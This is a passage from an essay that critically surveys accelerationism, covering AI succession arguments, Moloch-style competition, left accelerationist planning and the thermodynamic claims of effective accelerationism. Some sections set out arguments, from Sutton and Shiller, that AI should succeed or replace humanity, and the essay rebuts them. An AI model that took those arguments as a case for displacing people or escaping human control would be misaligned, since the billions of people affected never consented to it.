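Both leave the umbrella at home. Ben's total is five-sixths of Ann's for every action, so nobody could tell from their choices which of them expects rain and which minds it. Since intelligence plainly affects beliefs, Taylor infers that it probably affects values too. This inference is weaker than the mathematics, because an engineer could still build a machine that stores beliefs and values separately, even if nobody could tell them apart from its behaviour. Taylor puts less weight on this argument than on a related one about limited minds. No real agent can do all the calculations that the theory demands, but agents get closer to doing so as they become more intelligent. Their values therefore change by becoming more consistent.

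Taylor models this process with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Computer programs bet on the statements in a market, and a theorem prover settles the bets it can. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, and the market can arrive at any probability for those that is consistent with the rest. She treats the market as a model of a developing mind. The mind's opinions on such statements change as it develops, which they would not do if they were orthogonal to intelligence, but two such minds may still end up disagreeing.

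She concedes a good deal to Land. She thinks that values people hold after reflection are better than values they have never examined, and she would take his pill. She doubts that anyone can align a superintelligence with the values humans have now, because those values are too unformed to apply to the universe as it really is. At the end of the essay she roughly guesses that intelligence and values are only "3 degrees off", which is almost Land's diagonal, though she admits it is unclear what question this answers.

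But she does not think Land has refuted Yudkowsky, and she sees no good reason to doubt that something close to a paperclip maximizer is possible in theory. She compares influencing the future to steering a boat in a current. The crew gets nowhere by ignoring the current or drifting with it, so they have to plot a course that takes it into account.

Taylor also suggests that a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer would behave alike for perhaps a million years. Both would try to turn much of the Earth into computers, capture the Sun's energy and send probes across the galaxy, and they would differ only in what they did afterwards. This understates the difference for anyone alive at the beginning. On her own account, a friendly AI that took human bodies apart might first scan the people into simulations where they could go on living, which a paperclip maximizer would have no reason to do.

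In a comment on Taylor's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai replied that if superintelligences can end up with different values, getting the right ones matters as much as ever. Taylor answered that people have less influence than the orthogonality thesis implies, because whatever they put into a machine will change into something else as it develops. That may be a reason to expect less from steering, but it doesn't justify deferring to whatever emerges. If intelligence only partly determines values, the values a mind ends up with still depend partly on where it started.

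### What competition does to values

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes with horror the competition that Land relies on. He uses the name "Moloch" for situations in which competition pushes everyone into a result that nobody wants. Moloch was a god to whom people sacrificed their children, and he appears in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*.

One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month. If all 1,000 farms pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. If one farmer then switches his filter off, he saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Each of them can gain $299 by doing the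 same, whatever the rest do. Once 400 farmers have switched off, the polluters earn only $600, less than when everyone ran a filter, but those who still run one earn $300. They therefore still gain by switching off, and when all of them have, nobody earns anything.

Alexander thinks the same logic covers arms races, sweatshops and much else. Whenever people compete for one thing, someone can get ahead by sacrificing something else that people value. The others must then make the same sacrifice or drop out, and afterwards nobody is ahead and what they sacrificed is gone. He thinks the damage has been limited so far because there are sometimes resources to spare, some sacrifices are physically impossible, firms have to please customers and keep workers alive, and people can make and enforce agreements. He expects technology to weaken most of these limits. A firm that needs no workers, for instance,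 has no commercial reason to look after them. He hopes people will build a superintelligence that has human values and is strong enough to stop the competition before it destroys everything else they care about.

Land accepts the description but doesn't share the regret. He thinks competition also produced everything of value, including the human brain, and that a value that can't survive competition has no claim to protection. But this repeats his mistake about the origins of goals. Competition may have produced people's capacity for love, but that doesn't oblige them to let competition take it away. Winning also doesn't show that the winner is good. Few people would call it an improvement when an invasive weed wipes out a meadow.

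In his post "Intelligence and the Good", Land describes even a confused struggle towards greater intelligence as "immanently 'good'", and explains that by "good" he means "self-improving". People can use the word that way, but they would then need another word for what they mean when they ask whether a future is worth having.

The competition might also end. A world government, or a lasting coalition of states or machines, could prevent new rivals from arising and then pursue whatever it liked. Cells evolved under selection, yet they formed bodies that suppress selection within them. The tens of trillions of cells in a human body mostly restrain their own growth, and the body destroys many of those that do not. This arrangement can fail, as it does in cancer, but it usually holds for decades.

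Land's defenders reply that a ruling coalition could never relax. It would have to watch for threats, police its own members and prepare for dangers it had not yet imagined, all of which takes intelligence. That is true, but the coalition would need intelligence only as a means, and could use the rest of its resources for something else. Taylor objects that Land, in his own political writing, expects successful governments to learn by running experiments that imitate outside competition. She asks why a government that did this well enough could not become permanent. People would have good reason to fear a permanent government, since its mistakes would be permanent too. But if one is possible, we can no longer be sure of Land's prediction that intelligence for its own sake must win.

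### Negarestani and the authority of reasons

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani agrees with Land that humanity should not treat its present nature as sacred. According to *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le, 2019), Negarestani wrote his first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), under the influence of Land's nihilism, in which extinction is a limit that human concepts cannot reach beyond. By *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), he had abandoned this nihilism for a philosophy of reason that draws on Hegel and the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom.

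Negarestani set out the alternative in *The Labor of the Inhuman*, a two-part essay of 2014. He argues that being human means taking part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, not merely belonging to a biological species. Anyone who makes a claim takes on commitments, many of them unforeseen. Someone who says that everyone deserves a fair trial may discover that this includes people she hates, and she must then either extend the protection to them or withdraw the claim. As people work out what follows from their commitments, they revise their picture of themselves, perhaps until it has little in common with the one they started from. Negarestani calls this inhumanism and regards it as the continuation of humanism.

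Negarestani's inhumanism could therefore lead as far from present-day humanity as Land's process does. But in Land's process a change lasts if the minds that adopt it win, whereas in Negarestani's someone has to be able to justify the change, and others can challenge the justification.

Negarestani returned to the argument in December 2025 with his polemic against Land on Triple Ampersand. He had been asked for an account of his own philosophy, and he wrote that contrasting it with Land's philosophy forces a decision about what counts as philosophy. He accuses Land's followers of treating whatever wins as true because it wins. They say that thought cannot steer the process, and he answers that thinking partly consists of designing the means of steering it.

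Negarestani's objection is strong against anyone who argues for Land's view, because arguing means asking people to accept a view for its reasons, not because its supporters have beaten them. It is less help in deciding what to do about a real machine. A system might be excellent at producing reasons and still not care about them, as a good lawyer can argue for a side she does not believe in. And if its reasoning became too complex for people to follow, they could no longer tell a justification from a trick. He can say that such a machine would not have earned anyone's deference, but it might still have power.

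### The view that AI should succeed humanity

Others reach a similar conclusion to Land's with much less philosophy. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec, the roboticist Land quotes, described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, who would eventually go their own way while their parents faded out. *Paperclips can't fight back* quotes *The Singularity Is Near*, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil writes that "dumb" matter will become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence", which he calls the ultimate destiny of the universe. But Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines rather than be replaced by them.

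The most prominent advocate today is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he said that people should prepare for the handover to AI and not fear it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by it, is inevitable. He also thinks people can take pride in it, as the moment when the universe moves from things that copy themselves to things that somebody designs.

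His argument for inevitability relies on the absence of a common authority, but that absence may not last, and governments with deep disagreements have still signed arms treaties. The link between intelligence and power is also weaker than he suggests. Humans dominate chimpanzees, but the cleverest humans do not usually run countries. A close link is more plausible for machines far more intelligent than any person, especially if people hand them control of companies and armies. Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good, just as the inevitability of death does not stop people from working hard to postpone it.

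Machines differ from children in ways that make succession less natural than the comparison suggests. Children inherit their parents' emotional make-up and grow up in their culture, so a family can expect to recognize much of itself in them. If the orthogonality thesis is even roughly right, a machine need not resemble its makers in anything they care about. Parents also expect to die of old age with their children around them, whereas a handover to AI might happen while billions of people who never agreed to it are still alive.

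The philosopher Derek Shiller made a more careful case in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argued that people have strong moral reasons to leave the future a much better world when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice. He thought that if people could create artificial beings whose lives went far better than human lives, they should arrange for humanity to die out so that those beings could have the Earth's resources. The argument assumes that what matters is the amount of well-being in the world, whoever has it. Someone who thinks morality is mainly about what people owe to one another, or who values humanity's own projects and relationships, has no reason to accept that assumption.

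Shiller's argument also requires the replacements to have lives that can go well. A machine could be brilliant at science and engineering and have no experiences. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a future full of technological wonders with nobody to enjoy them, and called it "a Disneyland without children". Supporters of e/acc reply that evolution favours conscious minds, but nobody yet has a test for whether a machine is conscious.

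Some people who would welcome a successor draw the opposite practical conclusion from Land's. The writer Dan Faggella thinks humanity should eventually hand the future to what he calls a worthy successor, a mind so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide what happens to life. He wants international governance of advanced AI before then, because he thinks a race between companies could easily produce an unworthy successor.

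## Can the technology be kept and capitalism replaced?

The left accelerationists Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek argued in their 2013 manifesto that capitalism had produced extraordinary technology and was now wasting it. They wanted an economy in which people would work less and share what the machines produced.

Williams and Srnicek agree with Land that capitalism moves fast, but they accuse him of confusing speed with acceleration. In physics, a change of direction counts as acceleration, so a car rounding a bend at a steady speed is accelerating. They think capitalism is not accelerating in this sense, because firms move quickly but always towards profit, like a car holding a steady speed on a straight road.

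In *Escape Velocities*, Williams (2013) connects this to a disagreement about freedom. Land wants capital to be free from human interference, while Williams wants people to be free to govern themselves by rules they have reasons for, which requires institutions as well as the absence of obstacles. Left accelerationism is therefore a theory of steering, whose supporters welcome rapid technological change but refuse to leave its direction to the market.

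### Does capitalism hold technology back?

Williams and Srnicek complained that companies fought over patents and tried to monopolize ideas, while consumers got slightly better versions of the same gadgets. Williams added that the American and Soviet space programmes shrank from the 1970s under political pressure and budget cuts. The manifesto also cited the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1930 expected people eventually to work three hours a day.

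The claim that capitalism slows technology down is much less convincing now than it was in 2013. Since then private companies have built large language models, made batteries far cheaper, and landed and reused rockets, although Williams and Srnicek thought only a post-capitalist society could fulfil the promise of the old space programmes. Public money paid for some of the companies' work, including many of the rocket launches.

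Williams and Srnicek also make a more cautious claim that is easier to defend, which is that capitalism directs technology towards needlessly narrow ends. Doctors hold a new antibiotic in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to it, so a drug that could save many lives sells badly, and several large companies have stopped looking for new ones. Working hours have fallen a long way since 1870, but most full-time workers still work more than twice the fifteen hours a week that Keynes predicted.

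### Cybersyn and the case for planning

Williams and Srnicek call existing infrastructure a springboard to post-capitalism and see no need to smash it. A supermarket chain, for example, already predicts what each shop will sell and sends out lorries to match. Planners could use similar software to supply clinics or schools. Other systems would be harder to reuse. Some warehouse software times workers' pauses so that employers can get more work out of them, and it is hard to see what use a society that wanted shorter hours would have for it. Williams and Srnicek concede that today's platforms favour capitalism, but they expect that people will be able to reprogram them.

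Their main example of planning is Project Cybersyn, which the British cybernetician Stafford Beer designed for Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile between 1971 and 1973. As Williams describes it, Cybersyn had four parts: a national network of telex machines linked to one mainframe computer, software that checked the performance of factories, a simulator of the economy, and an operations room. The government had nationalized many factories and needed to know what was happening in them, so each factory sent in a few figures, such as its output and its number of absent workers. If a figure moved outside its normal range, the software alerted the factory's own managers. It alerted higher officials only if the managers did not fix the problem within a set time. This is negative feedback, as in Land's thermostat, but most corrections happen close to the problem, where delays are short.

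When lorry owners went on strike against the government in October 1972, the telex network helped officials find out where goods were short and direct the lorries that were still running. But the operations room never got beyond a prototype, and the military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

Williams and Srnicek blame the failure of Cybersyn, and of similar Soviet experiments in the 1950s and 1960s, on the political and technological limits of the time. That is reasonable for Chile, because the coup that ended the project is not evidence that the software failed. But Cybersyn lasted two years and was never completed, so it can't show that planning works either. It also dealt with existing factories rather than choosing which new technologies to develop, which is the harder job that left accelerationists want planners to do.

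### Who would plan, and what for?

Williams and Srnicek dismiss much of the left's activity, such as marches and occupations, as "folk politics" that cannot defeat a global system. They want institutions that develop post-capitalist ideas, on the model of the Mont Pelerin Society, which free-market economists founded in 1947 to spread their own ideas. They also want to bring the media as close as possible to popular control and to unite workers whose jobs are insecure and scattered.

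The "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" defines democracy by its goal, which it calls collective self-mastery, rather than by voting and discussion alone. It also allows for secrecy and exclusion. It calls for the central authority to be under collective control but doesn't explain how the public would remove planners who served themselves. This is a weakness in a theory of steering, because without a way to remove them it is hard to call the planners' choices collective.

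Srnicek and Williams's 2015 book *Inventing the Future* makes more definite demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income for everyone, and an end to the belief that people must work to deserve an income. These demands support one another. If a machine that can clean an office costs $30,000 a year and a cleaner earns $25,000, the employer keeps the cleaner. But if a basic income lets cleaners refuse any job paying less than $35,000, the employer buys the machine, and the cleaner still has something to live on. Land relied on the same mechanism when he argued that strikes push employers to buy machines, but Srnicek and Williams want to use it deliberately.

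The mechanism depends on employers responding to costs, so it would have to start inside a market economy. Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 265 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion before any savings on other benefits, nearly half of what the federal government spent in 2025.

### Can technology advance without capitalism?

Land replies that Williams and Srnicek rely on a "wholly artificial distinction" between capitalism and technological acceleration. He is right only by definition if "capital" means whatever speeds up history. If he means that technology cannot keep advancing without markets and private ownership, his claim can be tested against some historical cases.

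People can develop major technologies without expecting to sell them. The Soviet Union had almost no private industry when it launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into space in 1961. The American defence department paid for the ARPANET, from which the internet grew. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, a publicly funded physics laboratory, and CERN made it free for anyone to use in 1993.

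Land could answer that competition drove the space race too, because each superpower's successes spurred the other to do more. That is true, but then the cause is rivalry, and rivalry doesn't require profit.

The Soviet Union was much worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. It put people into orbit while its citizens queued for poor consumer goods, and from the late 1960s its computer industry concentrated on copying IBM's machines. The internet had relatively few users until companies began selling access to it. A planner can give a rocket programme a clear target and the best engineers, but improving a million ordinary products takes many small experiments, and no fully planned economy has done that as well as market economies have. The distinction between capitalism and technology therefore holds up well for invention, but left accelerationists still have to show how new technology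 would spread.

### Unconditional accelerationism

Unconditional accelerationists drop political programmes. A primer published on Neon Vagabond presents their view as a theory of the process underlying all the factions, with no conditions on what that process should lead to.

Edmund Berger argues for this view in Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017). He says that planners have to observe and classify whatever they want to control, but that trade and technology keep making society more complicated than they can follow. He borrows a calculation about homeostats, machines that the cybernetician Ross Ashby built to change their own settings at random until they became stable. Four connected homeostats with 25 settings each have 25⁴ (about 390,000) combinations and can settle in a couple of seconds. A hundred have 25¹⁰⁰ combinations, a 140-digit number,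 and the search could take far longer than the age of the universe. Berger concludes that planners could succeed only by reducing the variety of what people do, including the tools they make.

The calculation assumes that every machine is connected to every other and that all of them have to settle at once. If the hundred homeostats form 25 separate groups of four, they need less than a minute, even if the groups settle one after another. Ashby recognized that systems adapt much faster when their parts can settle separately. Governments divide up problems in a similar way. To take the lead out of petrol, they had to regulate fuel producers but could ignore nearly everything else in the economy. Berger's argument therefore works better against planning a whole economy than against steering one technology.

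His practical advice is also hard to reconcile with his theory. He recommends agorism (trading outside the state's reach, for example on black markets) and exit (leaving institutions instead of reforming them). He says these would further the process, so he must think people can affect it. If thousands of people took up agorism because they had read the same essays, their action would be close to the collective action he considers futile.

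Vincent Garton, quoted in Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism*, denies that the lesson is to do nothing. He tells people to "Do what thou wilt" and "Let go". Xenogothic takes this to mean acting outside parties and other institutions, which have too narrow an idea of what is possible.

As personal advice, this resembles the Stoic teaching that people should not worry about what they cannot control, but it is little help with public questions. A woman who campaigns for a treaty on AI is doing what she wills, and an unconditional accelerationist can tell her only that she will fail. She could better judge whether he is right by studying earlier treaties. A commenter on Berger's essay also warned that if most people stop trying to direct technology, a smaller group may direct it without their knowledge.

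### Noys's criticism

Noys attacked accelerationism from the left in *Malign Velocities* (2014). He traced it back through cyberpunk fiction and early Soviet enthusiasm for factory discipline to the Italian Futurists, who worshipped speed and machines, and some of whom became Fascists. He argued that accelerationists turn the misery of work under capitalism into a fantasy of merging with the machine. *Critique of Accelerationism* summarizes a simpler objection from the Italian theorist Franco Berardi, that acceleration in itself only makes capital more powerful.

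In his 2025 essay, Noys says accelerationism failed to last partly because its supporters did not examine technology critically. He thinks they were right to question the fear of technology on parts of the left, but mostly replaced that fear with love. This is a little unfair to Williams and Srnicek, who wrote that technology would never be enough without political action. The criticism is fairer when applied to their plans for repurposing technology, since they name very few machines and don't explain how to convert them.

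Noys finds that accelerationism now survives mainly on the right, among violent racists and in e/acc, while the left's version has taken "more sober and restrained forms". But he thinks large language models have made its questions more pressing, especially whether machines will replace people and who controls the technology. He worries that talk of merging with machines will distract from the second question, which Marxists used to call control of the means of production.

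### Srnicek on AI

Srnicek now writes mostly about control. In *What is Left Accelerationism and Post-Work?*, a podcast interview with The Blockchain Socialist, he discusses why he no longer likes the term "accelerationist". His latest book, *Silicon Empires*, is about the companies and governments competing to dominate AI.

*AI interregnum* (Čerkez, 2026) reviews the book, which divides the AI industry into four layers. The bottom layer is chips, and Nvidia has up to 92 per cent of the market for the graphics processors that AI needs. The next is cloud computing, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google have about 64 per cent of that market. The top two layers are AI models and the applications that use them. These layers are more competitive, but many of the smaller developers depend on the big technology companies for money. In 2023, Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied two-thirds of the $27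 billion invested in AI.

Srnicek argues in The Blockchain Socialist's *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek* that AI is consolidating Big Tech's power. His argument is close to Berardi's objection, and it makes repurposing the technology look harder than it did in 2013. A left-wing government could copy a model's software cheaply, but it would still need chips and data centres to run it. But a government that wanted to regulate or take over the industry would have only a few owners to deal with.

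Those owners also disagree with one another. Public Seminar (2026), in another review of the book, reports that Nvidia favours more open trade, while start-ups such as OpenAI want to restrict foreign access to American computing infrastructure. Both need government support, which gives officials some influence over the outcome.

Srnicek's account of China gives the best evidence that a state can do more than choose between companies. From late 2020, the Chinese government fined technology firms, refused mergers and blocked a $34 billion share sale by the payments company Ant Group. According to Public Seminar, this brought the industry into line with the government's goals. The government has since concentrated on spreading AI through many industries. Srnicek thinks this strategy may serve China better in the long run than the American pursuit of the most advanced models, but he attributes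 it largely to China's shortage of advanced chips, so the government did not choose its direction freely.

A left accelerationist government would also have to overrule investors, and the Chinese case shows that a strong state can. But the Chinese government overruled them for the state's own purposes and did not give workers a three-hour day.

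## Does physics give a reason to accelerate?

Left accelerationists want people to choose where technology goes, while effective accelerationists think the laws of physics already favour one direction. Guillaume Verdon, who co-wrote effective accelerationism's founding text under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, is a Canadian physicist who worked at Google and now runs Extropic, which develops energy-efficient AI hardware.

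His argument uses two terms from thermodynamics. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, and entropy is a measure of disorder, which rises as energy spreads out. A car turns the free energy in petrol into motion and then into heat in the air, brakes and tyres. The energy still exists, but it can no longer move the car. Physicists call this dissipation. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy does not fall, except in tiny, brief fluctuations.

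Beff Jezos and bayeslord begin with the origin of life, arguing that matter rearranges itself to capture more of the energy flowing through it. They call this dissipative adaptation and credit the idea to the physicist Jeremy England. Living things use the energy they capture to make copies of themselves, which capture more. Intelligence lets them find new resources faster than evolution alone would. Jezos and bayeslord also describe companies and states as larger organisms made of people, and say that capitalism directs resources to those useful to civilization. They expect more intelligent machines to continue the process. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" towards "greater and smarter civilizations" that extract energy on ever larger scales.

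Verdon measures this progress on the Kardashev scale, named after the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 proposed classifying civilizations by how much power they use. The astronomer Carl Sagan later turned Kardashev's types into a continuous scale:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is power in watts. A Type I civilization uses 10¹⁶ watts, on the scale of a planet's resources. Type II uses 10²⁶, roughly the output of a star, and Type III uses 10³⁶, roughly that of a galaxy. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives K = 0.73. Each increase of 0.1 in K requires ten times as much power. Reaching Type I would take 500 times today's power, which growth of 2 per cent a year would produce in a little over 300 years.

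### England's bound

A film of a glass smashing looks absurd in reverse, because fragments almost never jump together. Physicists can make this exact: the more entropy a process produces, the less likely its reverse is. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied the idea to things that copy themselves. Let g be the rate at which a replicator makes copies, and d the rate at which a new copy turns back into exactly the ingredients that went into it. Then

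s ≥ ln(g/d)

where s is the total entropy produced in making one copy, in units of Boltzmann's constant. Equivalently, g/d can be at most eˢ. If s is 10, the ratio can be at most about 22,000. So if a copy reverts on average once a year, the replicator can copy itself at most 22,000 times a year, or about once every 24 minutes. If s is 20, the ceiling on the ratio rises to about 485 million.

England's upper limit on how fast a replicator can grow does not cause growth. He assumes from the start that the replicator exists and that its population is growing. He concludes that, of two otherwise identical replicators, the one that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster.

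England's own example shows how much the other conditions matter. One RNA molecule can copy itself in about an hour and has a half-life of about four years. By his estimate it must give off at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and experiments suggest that it gives off about 10. DNA is far more durable, with a half-life of about 30 million years. To copy itself equally fast by the same reaction, it would have to give off 16, which is more than the reaction supplies. RNA's fragility may therefore have been an advantage early in life's history. England writes that one way for a replicator to succeed is to be "simpler in construction and more prone to spontaneous degradation", which is hard to reconcile with the view that physics favours greater and smarter civilizations. In MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow*, he claimed only that the approach helps in thinking about the selection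 forces on early nucleic acids.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that even the ceiling has little bearing on real organisms. A dying bacterium leaves debris rather than turning back into sugar and oxygen, so d is not its death rate. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, the preprint of his paper, allowed for this by assuming that a cell is less likely to revert than to have all its protein bonds break. He then calculated that the gut bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than three times the minimum possible heat. But nobody has seen a bacterium die by having all its protein bonds break. Kolchinsky instead uses the observed death rate, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, and gets a minimum entropy of 7.6 per division. The actual figure is about 330 billion, so a limit based on death rates rules out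 almost nothing.

He also finds that d cannot be a fixed rate per individual. If it were, the minimum entropy per copy would rise without limit as the population grew, even though making a copy takes no more entropy in a large population than in a small one. For a million replicators, the minimum per copy would be nearly 14 units higher than for a single one.

### Does matter tend to capture more energy?

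Beff Jezos and bayeslord claim much more than an upper limit. They write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. The exponential in England's 2013 paper relates the probability of a process to that of its reverse, not to the probabilities of other possible outcomes. Burning a library would produce a great deal of entropy, and the ashes would never turn back into books, but that doesn't make libraries likely to burn down.

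England's later work does compare different outcomes. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique of e/acc on LessWrong, goes through his equation for a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings while an outside source drives it. Which of two outcomes is likelier depends on four things:

- how close each is to thermal equilibrium, the state in which nothing further happens without outside energy
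- how easily the system could go back from each
- how much energy the system dissipates on average on the way to each
- how much that dissipation varies from one route to another

More dissipation makes an outcome more likely if the other three factors are equal. For anything as complicated as a planet, they won't be equal, and nobody can calculate them. The critique assumes England's mathematics is correct, and *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) rederived the relation behind his 2013 bound from different assumptions. But the equation predicts little without detailed chemistry and biology.

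If producing entropy were the goal, life would be a poor way to do it. Sunlight that falls on a tree eventually becomes heat, but so does sunlight that falls on bare soil. A dark forest absorbs more light than pale sand, but a car park would absorb just as much. Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth and has no life. By the critique's calculation, dropping a supply of nutrients into a black hole produces more entropy than bacteria could by feeding on it for any number of generations.

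Replicators can spread under the right conditions, as life on Earth has. In *Physico-chemical conditions for self-replication*, Sarkar simulated a simple chemistry and found that replicators grew exponentially under only some conditions. The replicator had to react with only a few specific molecules, and the reactions that used it up had to be slower than the ones that copied it. Dissipative adaptation is a reasonable research idea about when such conditions arise, but it is not yet a general law that matter captures more and more energy.

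### Would a tendency make progress inevitable?

Verdon goes further in a 2026 interview, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, where he ties progress to the "generalized second law of thermodynamics" and calls it inevitable. This law is England's stricter version of the second law for changes that are hard to reverse. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) notes that some people consider the generalized version unnecessary, because the traditional law can already handle systems that exchange energy with their surroundings.

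Neither version requires intelligence to increase. Entropy rises both when a civilization builds a power station and when the civilization collapses and the station rusts. It would also keep rising if every government stopped AI research tomorrow. The second law is compatible with all of these futures, so it gives no reason to expect one over another.

England's equation for comparing outcomes doesn't help with the universe as a whole either, since it requires an outside source of energy and nobody knows of one. Astronomers have searched other stars and galaxies for the waste heat of civilizations high on the Kardashev scale, and have confirmed none. Such civilizations may be too young or too far away to detect, but if the universe exponentially favoured them, one would expect astronomers to have found some.

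Verdon himself describes how progress could fail. He imagines a world government that suppresses AI and leaves the Earth without the technology to defend itself when an asteroid arrives. He also says that people who refuse to climb the Kardashev scale will see others do it without them, but under a world government there would be no others on Earth to do it. He could mean that another species will, but then nobody on Earth needs to hurry.

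### From what happens to what people should do

Even if a law of increasing energy use were proven, we would still have to decide whether to welcome the increase. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that writers often move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. A reader of the e/acc notes illustrated the problem with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but tells her that the universe wills her death so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can nourish younger organisms. The doctor is right about the biology, but it doesn't justify his monstrous advice.

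Calling a statistical pattern the "will of the universe" treats it as a wish and hides this step. England carefully avoids this in his preprint, where he writes that physicists cannot attribute more agency to the atoms of a bacterium than to those of the sugar it eats. He adds that "self-replication" exists only relative to an observer who has decided what counts as a copy. Someone therefore has to decide that civilizations, and not bacteria or crystals, are worth multiplying, and they can't derive that decision from thermodynamics.

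According to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, supporters answer this objection by saying that anyone who fights the universe will lose. That changes the subject from whether the outcome is good to whether people can prevent it. The LessWrong critique replies that someone thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. If people have a choice about technology, physics can't be pushing them towards it very strongly.

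Verdon compares critics who say his ethics is not human-centred enough to people yelling at Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre of the universe. But Galileo described where the planets were and did not say what people should do as a result.

### Persistence as the goal

By 2026 e/acc was mostly dead as a movement, according to *The Slow Death of the Accelerationist* (2026). Verdon, whose slogan is "accelerate or die", still argues for it, including in a debate with Vitalik Buterin, a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration* (2026). In the Manifold interview he argues that to last, a system has to predict its surroundings and capture enough free energy to maintain itself. He treats pleasure and pain as rough signals of whether a creature is likely to survive, and would rather measure energy capture directly.

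This is e/acc's best answer to Hume. Most people want civilization to last, and once they want that, facts about what makes things last give them reasons to act. Verdon's asteroid is a fair example, because a society without rockets could not deflect one. But the argument only supports having enough energy and knowledge to survive, not growing as fast as possible. Verdon says he wants to maximize civilization's "coherence time", meaning how long it keeps itself going, and anyone with that aim should avoid technologies that might end civilization. Whether to build AI faster then depends on how dangerous it is, which we can't learn from the laws of thermodynamics.

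Lasting a long time doesn't always take much energy either. Some bacteria survive starvation by becoming spores, which use almost no energy and can last for decades. Verdon connects persistence with energy capture by drawing on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who holds that organisms act to minimize "free energy". But Friston means a statistical quantity that is high when an organism's model of the world fits badly with what it senses, while Verdon wants to maximize the kind of free energy that runs engines. Verdon says the two ideas are correlated, and he is working with people from Friston's lab on papers about his framework. A hungry animal that predicts well does catch more food, but spores are an exception to the correlation.

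Verdon's change from entropy to captured energy deals with the problem of the black hole, which captures energy without keeping anything alive, because he now counts only energy that goes towards sustaining and expanding civilization. But no equation in physics distinguishes that energy from the rest, and he singled it out because he values civilization.

Measuring progress by energy use also gives odd results. A city that replaces its 60-watt light bulbs with 10-watt LEDs gets the same light but moves slightly down the Kardashev scale. Verdon would probably expect the city to spend the savings on other uses of energy, and cheaper energy services often do increase demand. But he also admires the human brain for running on only 20 watts, and his company tries to make AI use less power per calculation. A commenter on the LessWrong critique compared counting energy to judging programmers by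 how many lines of code they write.

Verdon doesn't treat persistence as the highest good when he talks about politics. He describes a world government that uses a single powerful AI to control what people think, and says, "I would rather die than let that outcome happen". He also thinks such a government would stifle progress, but most people who would choose death over living under it would do so because they value freedom, as he evidently does. The Kardashev scale doesn't measure freedom, so a tyranny that covered the solar system with solar panels would still rank very high on it.

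### Variety and selection

Verdon's other main argument is that civilization survives by trying many things at once. He and bayeslord cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they state as a rule that average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. In an industry, this would mean that the more firms differ in growth rate, the faster selection raises the average. Suppose that half of an industry grows at 10 per cent a year and the other half doesn't grow. The average growth rate is 5 per cent at first, and rises to 5.24 per cent after a year because the growing half is now larger. If the two halves had grown at 6 and 4 per cent, the average would have risen only to 5.01 per cent.

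This is a good reason to be wary of making everyone do the same thing. But this reasoning works because one firm can fail while the rest carry on. If a single failure could destroy the whole industry, no firms would be left to select from. The physicist Steve Hsu, who interviewed Verdon and is largely sympathetic, suggested that worried people would accept as much variety as possible as long as the risk of disaster for humans stayed low. Verdon replied that this trade is impossible because disruptive inventions also come from the extreme outcomes.

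People often make that trade. Drug companies test thousands of compounds on cells and animals before giving any to patients, and biologists study dangerous viruses in sealed laboratories. These rules stop some useful experiments along with the harmful ones, but they prevent far more of the worst outcomes than of the best ones. If an AI wiped out humanity, the loss of variety would also be catastrophic by the movement's own standard.

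Verdon adds that accelerationists have "a literal evolutionary advantage". He argues that people who build useful technology gain money and status, which makes them more likely to pass on their ideas and genes. The evidence is mostly against the claim about genes. Birth rates in most rich, technologically advanced countries are too low to maintain their populations, while the population of the Amish, who restrict their use of technology, doubles about every 20 years.

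The Amish rely on their neighbours' army and hospitals, so their success doesn't prove that a whole country could safely live as they do. A state that fell far behind its rivals in AI might well lose a war. But selection favours whatever reproduces or wins under the conditions of the time, which is not necessarily whatever uses energy fastest.

### Would unconscious machines lose?

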